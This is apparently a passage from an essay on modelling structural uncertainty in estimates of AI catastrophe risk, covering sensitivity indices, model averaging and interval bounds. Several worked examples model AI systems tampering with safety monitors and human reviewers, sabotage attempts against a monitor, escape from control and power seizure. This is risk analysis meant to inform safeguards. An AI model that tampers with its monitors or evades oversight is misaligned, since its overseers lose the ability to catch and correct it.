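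In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that a highly conjunctive model gives a biased answer compared with a broader range of models, so the essay's conclusions were misleading. Bates agreed that he had stated some of them too strongly and that they applied only to this kind of catastrophe, but he did not agree that other structures would necessarily raise the figure. A model with more routes to disaster might, for instance, assign more probability to deliberate misuse and less to an AI that escapes control. Neither had a second model to settle the point, and even with one, they would have had to decide how much weight to give each model.

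## Sensitivity analysis over several structures

A modeller who can't decide between several structures can build all of them and see how much the answer changes. Health economists, who use models to judge which treatments are worth paying for, often report each structure as a separate scenario. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues point out in *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (2006) that this leaves the decision maker to judge how credible each structure is. They recommend building the alternatives into a single model and treating the choice between them as another uncertain parameter. A variable that selects between two versions of one structural choice in this way is a structural switch.

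In *Detail or uncertainty?* (2022), Yliruka, Moret and Shah used a switch in a model of how to decarbonise heating in the United Kingdom. They were unsure how finely to divide the country, so they made the level of geographical detail an input, gave each level the same probability, and ranked this input against ordinary ones such as prices.

### From a list of choices to a set of runs

For a model of AI risk, the procedure has five steps:

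1. List the structural choices that a reasonable critic could dispute, such as a missing arrow or an omitted route to catastrophe.
2. Write each choice as a switch with two or more settings.
3. Run the model with every combination of settings.
4. For each run, record the estimated risk and the action that would reduce it most.
5. Work out how much of the spread in the estimates comes from each switch, and which switches change the preferred action.

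A switch should change one structural choice and nothing else. If one setting makes two steps independent and the other gives them a common cause, the modeller should keep each step's overall probability the same under both. Otherwise the comparison will mix a change of structure with a change of numbers. Some combinations of settings may also make no sense. For example, a switch for whether alignment arrives suddenly or gradually has no effect in a model that leaves out the arrival of alignment, so the modeller can merge those runs.

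The number of runs doubles with each two-way switch, so ten switches need 1,024 runs. This is feasible for a small Bayesian network. For slow models, Yliruka and colleagues used a method that samples only some of the combinations and ranks the inputs without giving exact shares.

### Eight versions of a two-step model

Take a model in which catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability of 0.4. Three of the disagreements between the rival models of AI risk supply the switches:

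- **Dependence.** The two steps are independent, and both happen with probability 0.16, or they share a hidden cause, and both happen with probability 0.25.
- **Race.** Nothing can interrupt the two steps, or catastrophe has to arrive before researchers solve alignment, which multiplies the probability of this main route by 0.535.
- **Second route.** The main route is the only one, or there is another, independent route with a probability of 0.05.

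If m is the probability of the two steps, r the race factor (1 or 0.535) and s the probability of the second route (0 or 0.05), then

risk = 1 − (1 − m × r) × (1 − s)

| Steps | Race | Second route | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | No | 0.160 |
| Shared cause | No | No | 0.250 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0.086 |
| Shared cause | Yes | No | 0.134 |
| Independent | No | Yes | 0.202 |
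| Shared cause | No | Yes | 0.288 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0.131 |
| Shared cause | Yes | Yes | 0.177 |

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, although the probability of each step is 0.4 throughout. The race switch accounts for about 56% of the variance in the eight results. The average risk is 0.225 in the four runs without the race and 0.132 in the four with it. Each lies 0.0465 from the overall average of 0.178, so the variance of these two averages is 0.0465² = 0.00216, compared with 0.00384 for all eight results. The same calculation gives about 30% for dependence and 12% for the second route.

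The remaining 3% or so comes from interactions, which arise when the effect of one switch depends on the setting of another. For example, a shared cause adds 9 percentage points to the risk without the race but 4.8 points with it, because the race factor shrinks the main route's contribution.

### Changing one choice at a time

Changing one choice at a time from the simplest version takes four runs instead of eight, but it misses how the choices interact. From a starting risk of 0.160, the shared cause adds 9 percentage points, the race removes 7.4 and the second route adds 4.2. The shared cause therefore looks like the most important choice, although the race accounts for almost twice as much of the variance across all eight versions. Adding the three changes together predicts a risk of 0.218 for the version with all three features, but running that version gives 0.177. The modeller would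 also miss the highest estimate, 0.288, which needs two changes at once.

Interactions can be much larger when safeguards back each other up. Suppose an AI system attempts something catastrophic with probability 0.2, and an automatic monitor and a human reviewer each miss the attempt with probability 0.1. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. Suppose also that the model includes a switch that lets the system tamper with the monitor, so that the monitor misses the attempt with probability 0.9, and another that does the same for the reviewer. Either switch alone raises the risk to 0.018, but both together raise it to 0.162, almost five times the 0.034 that a modeller would predict by adding the separate effects. A modeller who tested the switches only one at a time might decide that neither was worth modelling.

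The problem gets worse as the number of choices grows. With ten switches, changing one at a time covers 11 of the 1,024 structures. For ten inputs that vary continuously, Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, calculates that changing one at a time leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, because all the tested points lie inside a ball around the starting point, and in ten dimensions the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 0.25% of it. Yet varying one input at a time is the most popular form of sensitivity analysis in the literature, according to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed economics and finance papers and found eight that varied one input at a time and five that varied the inputs together.

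### The general index

The 56% for the race is an example of a Sobol' index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. As *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) explains, there are two common versions. The first-order index measures what an input contributes by itself, and the total-order index also includes every interaction that involves it. If Y is the model's output, Xᵢ is one input and X₋ᵢ stands for all the others, and the inputs vary independently, then

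first-order index = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total-order index = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The first-order index measures how much the average output varies between settings of the input. The total-order index measures how much the output still varies when all the other inputs are fixed, averaged over their settings. In the example, the total-order indices are 59% for the race, 32% for dependence and 12% for the second route. They add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every switch involved in it.

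A switch between two structures can also have intermediate settings. In *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, Portone, White and Hart (2025), who work on physics models at Sandia National Laboratories, replace a doubtful assumption with a range of possible modifications. They then calculate one sensitivity index for all the numbers that describe the modification. Their method doesn't need data on outcomes, so it suits events that have never happened. In the two-step model, suppose the hidden condition is present half the time, and each step has probability 0.4 + d when it is present and 0.4 − d when it is absent. Both steps then happen with probability 0.16 + d². Independence is d = 0, the shared cause in the table is d = 0.3, and a modeller could let d take any value in between.

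All these indices depend on the probabilities that the modeller assigns to the inputs, a weakness that *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) examines. The figures above treat both settings of each switch as equally likely. If the modeller were 90% sure that the race belongs in the model, its share would fall from 56% to 40%, while the share for dependence would rise to 33% and the share for the second route to 25%. The eight estimates would stay the same, so they are worth publishing alongside the shares.

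### Whether the preferred action changes

A funder or regulator usually wants to know what to do, and a large spread in the estimates may have no bearing on that. Suppose a funder can afford one of three measures:

- Better containment cuts the probability of the second step by a quarter.
- More alignment research doubles the yearly chance of solving alignment, which lowers the race factor from 0.535 to 0.365.
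- Closing the second route removes its 5% risk.

The next table shows how many percentage points each measure takes off the risk in each structure.

| Steps | Race | Second route | Containment | Research | Closing the second route | Best measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | No | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | Containment |
| Shared cause | No | No | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | Containment |
| Independent | Yes | No | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0 | Research |
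| Shared cause | Yes | No | 3.3 | 4.3 | 0 | Research |
| Independent | No | Yes | 3.8 | 0 | 4.2 | Closing the second route |
| Shared cause | No | Yes | 5.9 | 0 | 3.8 | Containment |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.6 | Closing the second route |
| Shared cause | Yes | Yes | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Closing the second route |

Each measure is best in at least two structures, so the choice is not robust. Without the race, the model cannot represent the benefit of solving alignment sooner, so the zeros for alignment research are not evidence that the research is useless.

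Changing either the second-route switch or the race switch changes the best measure in three of the four possible cases. Changing the dependence switch changes it in only one, although dependence accounts for more than twice as much of the variance as the second route.

We can also estimate how much settling each question before choosing would improve the decision. If all eight structures are equally likely, containment is the best single choice, with an average reduction of 3.8 points. A funder who knew the right structure could choose the best measure for it, which would raise the average reduction to 4.5 points. Learning whether the race belongs in the model would provide about half of this 0.7-point gain, and learning whether the second route exists would provide about a third. Learning only whether the steps share a cause would provide none of it, because containment has the highest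 average reduction whether or not they do. A modeller who set research priorities by variance would therefore fund research on whether the steps share a cause before research on the second route, and that first project would not improve the decision.

This calculation requires the structural question to be an input in the model. *Characterizing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, a review by Bojke, Claxton and colleagues of methods for handling such questions, concludes that no other approach can inform a decision about whether to research them further.

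### Models that disagree on totals and agree on rankings

Jackson and colleagues argue in their workshop report that AI risk modellers should expect to keep several models. Two models might give very different figures for expected yearly damage and still rank interventions A, B and C in the same order. They consider a shared ranking a good sign, and suggest that it may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. When the models differ, modellers learn which assumptions have the most influence.

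The best evidence for this argument comes from epidemic models. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, rebuilt 37 published models of Ebola and ran them on the same invented population of 10,000 people. Without intervention, the projected number of cases ranged from 184 to 9,887. The team then tested five interventions, each changing the relevant rates by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals ranked first in 22 of the 37 models and first or second in 29.

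However, the exceptions were related to the models' structure. Reducing transmission in the community was the best intervention in six of the eight models that represented both hospitals and funerals explicitly. Li and colleagues estimated that choosing an intervention with knowledge of the right model would cut cases by a further 11% on average. Knowing the type of structure would provide 82% of that benefit, and knowing only whether the right model projected many or few cases would provide 12%. The ranking also depended on the assumed strength of the interventions. If health workers could halve community transmission while every other intervention still had a 30% effect, reducing community transmission would be best in 32 of the 37 models.

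Shea, Borchering and colleagues found similar agreement among 17 models of COVID-19 in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023). Sixteen groups projected the outcomes of four policies for reopening workplaces in a typical American county of about 100,000 people. Projected infections under full reopening varied widely, but every model ranked that policy worst on infections. The ranking reversed when the goal was to minimise the number of days that workplaces stayed closed. In the first round, some groups counted those days from different starting dates, which they corrected after a discussion. A ranking of policies for AI risk likewise means little unless the modellers agree on which outcome to reduce.

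The models in the COVID-19 study differed in many ways at once, and the recorded differences in structure and assumptions did not readily explain why their projections differed. When a modeller builds a set of models from switches instead, the choices vary in a known pattern, so the modeller can trace a difference in projections to its source.

*Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* notes that there is no need to combine the models if every structure recommends the same action. But agreement is weaker evidence when all the models leave out the same thing. A modeller could build many structures that leave out the race, and all of them would rank alignment research last.

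### Whether the order of importance is stable

Jackson and colleagues also report a proposal for checking a model without outcome data. The modeller reruns the analysis with probabilities from different experts and sees whether the variables keep the same order of importance. One way to measure importance is with Shapley values, which come from game theory. A switch's Shapley value is the amount of variance removed by learning its setting, averaged over all the orders in which the switches' settings could be learned. If the switches vary independently, this divides each interaction equally among the switches involved, so the shares always add up to 100%.

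In the two-step model, the Shapley values are 58% for the race, 31% for dependence and just under 12% for the second route. If another expert gives the second route a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.05, the values become 28%, 15% and 57%. The ranking is therefore unstable, and the modeller knows that this probability needs more work.

In the workshop report's terms, a stable ranking would show that the model is internally coherent, but not that it is accurate. The earlier modeller who never thought of competition would rank safety testing first whatever numbers the experts supplied, even though compulsory testing would achieve nothing. An unstable ranking doesn't prove that the structure is bad either, since the experts may disagree about the world.

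### Structure against parameters in climate economics

The modeller can use the same indices to check whether structure matters more than parameters. Suppose the probability of the main route is uncertain, and the modeller multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. This parameter then accounts for 56% of the variance, the three switches together for 36%, and interactions between the parameter and the switches for 8%. If the multiplier is 0.75 or 1.25 instead, the parameter's share drops to 27% and the switches' share rises to 70%. Which source of uncertainty accounts for the most variance therefore depends on how widely the modeller varies each one.

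Climate economists have studied this question with real models, and their two best-known comparisons seem to conflict. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) varied population growth, productivity growth and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide in six models that combine the economy with the climate. It found that parameters mattered more than structure for nearly every output. For the temperature rise by 2100, the standard deviation of the six models' averages was 26% of the total standard deviation, which, when squared, means structure accounted for about 7% of the variance.

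The exception was the social cost of carbon, which is the cost to society of emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The ratio was 80%, or about 64% of the variance, but only three of the models could calculate it. Their median estimates were about $18, $15 and $2 per tonne. The model with the lowest estimate used a different equation for the economic damage from warming.

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies. The discount rate (how much less future costs count than present ones) and the parameters of the damage equation explained only 35% of the variance that their statistical model accounted for. Most of the rest came from structural choices, such as which model a study used and whether it allowed warming to slow economic growth permanently.

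The two studies conflict much less when we compare the same output, since both find a large role for structure in the social cost of carbon. Their percentages are not directly comparable, though, because Gillingham and colleagues varied three parameters and left out others, including the discount rate, while Moore and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the estimates researchers had chosen to publish. Yliruka and colleagues found a similar contrast between outputs within a single model. Geographical detail made almost no difference to the total cost of heating, but it was the most important influence on how much capacity the electricity, gas and heat networks needed.

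For AI risk, the social cost of carbon is probably the closer analogy. It depends on a long chain of effects that ends in a disputed account of the damage, much as the probability of catastrophe depends on how society would respond to misbehaving AI systems. This similarity is a reason to test the structure of an AI risk model, but we can't infer from it how much of the uncertainty comes from the structure. When Carlsmith and Soares both used a chain of conditions, for instance, they disagreed mainly about the numbers.

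### Alternatives that nobody listed

The main limit of this method is that it covers only the alternatives somebody thought of. Gillingham and colleagues acknowledge that their six models do not cover every way to model the problem. They also suspect that the models' central projections are so similar because earlier comparisons led modellers to revise them.

Moore and colleagues measured part of this gap by surveying the researchers who had produced the estimates. The survey covered nine structural features, including tipping points in the climate. From the answers, they calculated that the features had probabilities of 58% to 69% of belonging in a good model, but each appeared in only 2% to 23% of the published estimates. Adding all nine to an otherwise unchanged estimate raised the median cost from $124 to $245 per tonne. Most studies had changed only one or two features of a simpler model,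 so some combinations were missing from the literature, and no statistical method could recover how the features in those combinations interact.

The dependence switch in the eight-run example leaves out a case described earlier, in which a hidden cause makes one step more likely and the other less likely, so that both happen with probability 0.07. Adding this as a third setting gives twelve structures and lowers the lowest estimate from 0.086 to 0.037. If the three settings are equally likely, dependence accounts for 59% of the variance instead of 30%, and the race for 26% instead of 56%. The modeller could not have learned this from the original eight results. Jackson and colleagues report that AI risk modellers have no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where lists of known attack methods exist.

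## Averaging over structures and its limits

In the sensitivity analysis, all eight versions of the two-step model counted equally. A modeller who finds some versions more credible than others can weight them accordingly and average their results. This method, called model averaging, comes from statistics, where researchers can often calculate the weights from data. AI risk modellers have no data on catastrophes, so their weights are mostly judgements, and these can affect the final estimate more than anything inside the models.

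### The averaging formula

Let Pᵢ be the probability of catastrophe in model Mᵢ, and let wᵢ be that model's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The average is

P(catastrophe) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

If there are data D, Bayes' theorem gives the weights:

wᵢ = P(Mᵢ | D) = P(D | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)

Here P(Mᵢ) is the model's prior probability, meaning its credibility before anyone looks at the data, and P(D | Mᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the data. The result is the model's posterior probability. A model gains weight if it made the data more probable than its rivals did. (The data may also change each model's own estimate, Pᵢ.)

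Two models of an automatic monitor that watches an AI system for sabotage might seem equally credible, though one implies that the monitor misses 10% of attempts and the other implies 40%. If testers stage ten attempts and the monitor misses two, that result has a probability of 0.194 under the first model and 0.121 under the second, so their weights become 0.62 and 0.38. The averaged miss rate is then 0.62 × 10% + 0.38 × 40%, or about 21.5%.

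### When no model on the list is true

These weights are the probabilities that each model is true, so they can add up to 1 only if one model on the list is true. Statisticians call such a list closed. *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models* (Strong, Oakley and Chilcott, 2012) explains that more data will push the weight of the true model on a closed list towards 1. If every model on the list is false, the list is open and this is no longer guaranteed.

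The weights may still settle on one model. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of attempts, so both models are wrong. If the testers stage 100 attempts and the monitor misses 20, the weight of the first model rises to 0.99 and the averaged miss rate falls to 10.3%. The average was nearly right after ten attempts but is now only about half the true rate, even though the weights suggest near certainty.

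One response is to weight models by how well they should predict new data. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) does this, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the posterior probabilities above with equal priors. If a model has k adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations and L is the highest probability that the model can give to the data, then

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

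BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

In both cases, the weight is proportional to e raised to minus half the criterion. BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC does once there are at least eight observations, and its penalty grows with the amount of data. Neither criterion would help in the monitor example, because the two models have no adjustable parameters, so their weights would be the same as before. The modeller in that example needs a better model. With an open list, researchers are expected to consider more models as data arrive.

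### Eight models of aneurysm surgery

In *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009) compared the two criteria on a real decision. Surgeons can repair a swollen abdominal artery with open surgery or by threading a graft through the blood vessels. A trial had followed patients for three years on average, and health economists had extended its results to the lifetimes of 74-year-old men. In their model, the graft had a 1.1% chance of being cost-effective if the health service would pay £20,000 for an extra year of life in full health.

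That result depended on three effects that the trial and earlier research had measured poorly. For example, the evidence that the graft led to more later deaths from aneurysms was six deaths in one group and one in the other. Leaving out all three effects raised the chance of cost-effectiveness to 52%. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples built a model for each of the eight combinations of including or leaving out these effects, and weighted the models.

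| Effect | Weight on including it, using AIC | Weight on including it, using BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm patients have a higher rate of cardiovascular death than the general population | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The graft increases cardiovascular deaths | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| The graft increases later deaths from aneurysms | 0.71 | 0.18 |

The averaged chance of cost-effectiveness was 6.9% with AIC and 35% with BIC. These differ because multiplying the weights gives the model with all three effects 31% of the total weight under AIC but 0.4% under BIC, and the model with none of them about 3% under AIC but 56% under BIC. At £20,000 the graft is probably not worth buying under either average. At £40,000 its chance of being cost-effective is 30% with AIC and 80% with BIC, so the choice of criterion could reverse the decision.

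Jackson, Thompson and Sharples prefer AIC here because the processes that lead to death are too complex for any of the models to be true. They also checked their assumption that the three choices were independent. When they treated the two questions about the graft's effects as having the same answer, the AIC average rose from 7% to 11%. Multiplying weights for separate structural choices can therefore be the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of dependent steps as if they were independent.

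The average left out a disagreement about how many patients die within 30 days of open surgery. In the trial 5% did, but hospital records suggested 8%, which would raise the graft's chance from 1.1% to 14.7%. How well the models fit the data doesn't show which source better represents future patients, so somebody has to judge. The formula still works with weights based entirely on prior beliefs, but Jackson, Thompson and Sharples advise analysts to report the separate scenarios as well.

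### Turning structural choices into parameters

Two years later, Jackson, Bojke and colleagues (2011) set out a more general procedure in *A Framework for Addressing Structural Uncertainty in Decision Models*. As with structural switches, the modeller first expands the model so that every structural choice becomes a parameter. If relevant data exist for a parameter, the modeller averages the versions of the model with and without it, weighting them by predictive ability. If not, experts can often state their beliefs about the parameter as a probability distribution. The paper applies this procedure to drugs that prevent blood clots and to treatments for psoriatic arthritis.

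Expanding a model can include cases that averaging over two structures leaves out. For example, suppose the probability that two steps towards catastrophe both occur is 0.16 if they are independent and 0.25 if they share a cause. Giving the two structures equal weight yields 0.205. In an expanded model, the probability is 0.16 + c, where c measures the dependence between the steps. An expert who thinks a shared cause could just as easily push the steps in opposite directions might treat all values of c between −0.09 and 0.09 as equally likely. The average probability is then 0.16, and the model covers every value from 0.07 to 0.25.

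Expansion also helps researchers plan research, the advantage that Bojke and colleagues stress in their review. A study can measure how fast arthritis progresses after a treatment stops working, but not which model is true.

Bojke and Claxton (2005), in *Characterising Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, tried the method on four medical models and found it technically feasible in only two. Adding further treatments to a comparison, for instance, was too complex to express as a parameter. In an AI risk model, adding a second route to catastrophe is easy because it takes only one more probability, but turning a chain of conditions into a race against time is harder because every step then also needs a date.

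Results can also depend on how the modeller combines the experts' answers. For *Using Expert Elicitation to Resolve Issues of Structural Uncertainty* (2006), Bojke, Claxton and Bravo Vergel asked 15 experts about the uncertain parts of an arthritis model, then calculated the value of resolving the uncertainty. The value was £12.6 million when they drew answers at random from the different experts, £4 million when they treated the answers as 15 imprecise measurements of one true value, and £5.5 million when they allowed for real differences between the experts. Some experts came closer than others on a question with a known answer, which is a reason to give them unequal weights.

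### Averaging over the direction of an arrow

A weighted average can also guide action when the modeller does not know which way an arrow points. For example, a regulator might notice that AI companies with more safety staff have fewer accidents. The staff may prevent accidents, or companies with few accidents may find it easier to recruit safety staff. Requiring companies to hire more safety staff would reduce accidents only in the first case.

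Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, identifies three conditions under which averaging improves such a decision:

- There is moderate or high uncertainty about the direction of the arrow.
- The effect of the action differs substantially between the two directions.
- The loss from a poor decision is sufficiently sensitive to the size of the effect.

Suppose the ideal hiring requirement is 1 if staff prevent accidents and 0 if they don't, and the loss is half the squared distance from the ideal. A regulator who is 60% confident that staff prevent accidents, but acts as if this were certain, chooses 1 and has an expected loss of 0.20. Choosing the probability-weighted average, 0.6, reduces the expected loss to 0.12. At 95% confidence, averaging reduces it by only about 0.001. If the ideal requirement when staff prevent accidents were 0.5 instead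 of 1, the reduction at 60% confidence would shrink from 0.08 to 0.02.

Kaptein tested the idea in 6,400 simulation runs. Each run generated between 10 and 500 observations of two variables, one of which caused the other, and a statistical method estimated the probability of each direction. Averaging over both directions reduced the loss by a mean of 0.103 compared with choosing the likelier one. The reduction was 0.144 when the method looked for the direction in which the leftover noise was unrelated to the supposed cause, and 0.062 when it compared simple regressions. The benefit was largest in small samples and roughly halved when actions were more expensive. The conditions were favourable, though, because Kaptein gave the data the irregularities that such methods need to identify a direction.

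Averaging can also make a decision worse. If the regulator's evidence justified 90% confidence instead of 60%, the averaged requirement of 0.6 would have an expected loss of 0.09, compared with 0.05 for choosing 1. Kaptein mentions this problem of badly calibrated weights, along with losses that have a threshold. For example, if each of two safety measures needs the whole budget to work, splitting the budget wastes all of it. But that failure comes from averaging the recommended actions. A regulator who averages the expected losses and then picks the action with the lowest average would never split the budget.

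### Weights for models of AI catastrophe

Even in health economics, researchers rarely have the data to weight a whole model. Strong and colleagues point out that nobody measures the total costs and health effects of competing policies over several decades. Data on an earlier outcome, such as a drug's effect after two years, can favour one version of the early part of a model but leave the rest untested. According to *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, models that are plausible in the short term may produce very different lifetime results.

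AI risk models have the same problem more severely. A major accident in the next few years would be evidence about whether deployed systems seek power, and it would shift weight towards models that had given such an accident a high probability. It would be weaker evidence about whether society could still contain the next system after the accident, which was one of the main points on which Carlsmith and Soares disagreed.

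Their estimates of 5% and 77% show how much depends on the weights. (The two men differ mainly in their numbers, but the calculation would be the same for two different structures.)

| Weight on the 5% model | Weight on the 77% model | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 8.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 73% |

Moving a tenth of the weight from one model to the other changes the average by 7.2 percentage points. The average falls below 10% only if the 5% model gets more than 93% of the weight. Someone who already believes the risk is 20% can get that figure by giving the 5% model 79% of the weight, and then the averaging has added nothing to their original opinion.

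It is also unclear what experts mean when they give such a weight. Carlsmith's six premises leave out routes to catastrophe that he acknowledges, so nobody should think his model is literally true. Strong and colleagues expect people to find it very difficult to assign probabilities to models, because a model is an abstraction that no one can observe. Experts could more easily judge one structural choice at a time, such as whether alignment research could finish before a catastrophe.

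### What an average of 41% conceals

With equal weights, the average is a figure that neither model supports. Sahlin, Helle and Perepolkin (2020) give a similar example from environmental risk in *This Is What We Don't Know*. If one expert puts the probability that a pest is present at 5% and another at 95%, a pooled figure between the two hides their disagreement. Sahlin and colleagues regard this situation as more uncertain than one in which both experts say 10%.

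Two models that both put the risk of a catastrophe at 41% have the same average as two that give 5% and 77%. The difference matters for a series of decisions, though not for a single bet. Suppose companies release two comparable AI systems in turn, each carrying this risk. If the risk is known to be 41% each time and the outcomes are independent, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in both releases is 35%. If the risk is either 5% both times or 77% both times, with equal probability, the chance is 48%. Surviving the first release would also be good evidence for the 5% model, lowering the estimated risk of the second to 19%.

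The average also doesn't show the value of learning which model is closer to the truth. Suppose a safety measure halves the risk but has drawbacks as bad as 10 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%. At 41%, adopting it brings a net gain of 10.5 points. A policymaker who first learned which model was right would adopt it only in the 77% case, for an average gain of 14.25 points. If both models gave 41%, learning which was right would have no value.

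### Ensembles and shared omissions

Despite these problems, the AI risk modellers at the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues see a set of models, or ensemble, as perhaps the most defensible way forward. One reason is that different questions need different models. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear near the threshold, whereas choosing between safety measures requires an accurate account of how each would work. A single model built for both could distort the answers.

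The workshop report's other reason for using several imperfect models is that they can correct or confirm one another. It argues that confidence in an estimate should increase if models with different assumptions give similar results. It cites weather forecasting, where averaging with weights based on past performance has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unweighted set of forecasts. Weather forecasters can adjust the weights because they soon find out whether it rained. AI risk modellers could use the same formula, but they lack such prompt feedback for adjusting the weights.

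As with shared rankings, agreement on an estimate means less when the models have the same omissions, which is likely if they come from one community. Suppose five models give estimates between 4% and 12%, and all of them leave out people who use obedient AI systems to seize power. If that route carries an independent risk of 10%, adding it raises the estimates to between 14% and 21%. Any weighted average of the original estimates would be at most 12%, which is below every corrected estimate. According to the workshop report, many current methods may produce only lower bounds, because their scenarios cover only part of the possible harm.

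AI risk models already overlap in this way. All eleven that Bates found use Carlsmith's structure, so treating them as independent would have given one person's choice of premises a great deal of weight. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples repeat another statistician's advice to choose reasonably well-supported models that make different predictions, since averaging models that all lead to the same conclusion achieves little. Recruiting modellers from fields such as nuclear safety and cybersecurity might help, but they could still all make the same error, and comparing their models would not reveal it.

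### Bounds in place of an average

A modeller could reserve some weight for structures that nobody has listed. If the 5% and 77% models each get a weight of 0.4 and unknown structures get the remaining 0.2, the known models contribute 32.8 percentage points. The unknown structures could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the total lies between 32.8% and 52.8%. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives a reason to take the unknown structures seriously, arguing that nobody can fully list the relevant events for frontier AI and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the set of outcomes is uncertain.

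Sahlin and colleagues suggest that, instead of averaging, modellers can keep the results as an unweighted set or report each structure as a separate scenario. Modellers can also replace single probabilities with intervals. A credal network is a Bayesian network with an interval for each entry in its probability tables. Its arrows stay fixed, so its bounds cover uncertainty about the probabilities but not about the graph. Bounds that allow for any dependence between steps are much wider. If two steps each have probability 0.4 and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that both happen could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

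Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends measures that separate evidence from ignorance. An expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides might also have stars. The probability based only on the sides you have seen is 1/3.

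This distinction can change what a disagreement appears to be about. In one survey, a group concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005. The concerned group's numbers might be C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998, and the sceptics' might be C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5. They would disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the participants for these numbers. Lohn thinks the groups probably do differ in Belief, given the arguments they found persuasive.

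Combining the experts' numbers again requires choosing a method. The next table applies the rules that Lohn describes to the estimates of 5% and 77%, assuming no ignorance on either side.

| Method | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 41% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 30% |
| Dempster's rule | 15% |
| Yager's rule | Belief 4%, Plausibility 78% |

Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, and Lohn recommends it for experts who have assessed the same evidence. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule are for independent evidence. Both multiply the two experts' numbers to find how far they agree and how far they conflict. Dempster's rule then discards the conflict and rescales the rest, whereas Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Carlsmith and Soares considered many of the same arguments, so pooling seems the most suitable, but a modeller who chose Dempster's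 rule would report half the risk that pooling gives.

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts still have to put numbers on something that may be impossible to quantify. Analysts have also had more practice estimating probabilities than Belief and Plausibility. Bounds also often don't determine a decision. The safety measure that is worthwhile only above a 20% risk isn't worthwhile at 5% but is at 77%. A policymaker who has only those two figures needs another rule to decide, and one who prepares for the worse case has in effect given the 77% model all the weight.

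## Estimating the error of a single structure

Averaging needs several models, and many modellers build only one. They can still ask how wrong that one might be. The gap that would remain between the output and the truth if every parameter were correct is the discrepancy:

Z = f(X) + δ

Here Z is the true value of the quantity, f(X) is the model's output at its true inputs X, and δ is the discrepancy between the two. O'Hagan, in *Academic pages*, traces the idea to a paper he wrote with Kennedy in 2001. In the physical sciences, modellers can often estimate δ by comparing a model's past outputs with measurements, but an AI risk modeller has to judge how large δ might be.

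The size of δ depends on which output the modeller needs. The earlier two-node model, which left out competition between AI companies, gave the correct overall probability of a dangerous release, so its discrepancy for that quantity was zero, but its discrepancy for the probability under compulsory testing was 12 percentage points.

### An error term for each doubtful step

The error of a whole model is hard to guess directly. Strong and colleagues think people can judge it only crudely, for example by saying whether the true answer might differ from the model's by a billion pounds, a million or a hundred. They therefore split the model into small calculations, called sub-functions, and ask whether each one would give a true output if its inputs were true. If not, they add an error term to that calculation. An expert who couldn't judge the whole model may be able to judge one sub-function,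 especially if people could in principle observe its output.

Strong and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of a model behind guidance from NICE, the body that advises the UK's National Health Service on which treatments to provide. For inactive patients, the model compares prescribing exercise with doing nothing. It calculates how many people take up exercise, how many keep it up, and how many then develop heart disease, stroke, diabetes or some combination of these. The output is the net benefit per person, with each extra year of life in full health valued at £20,000. They worked backwards from this output through the whole model. The next table gives some of their answers.

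| Calculation in the model | Would true inputs give a true output? |
|---|---|
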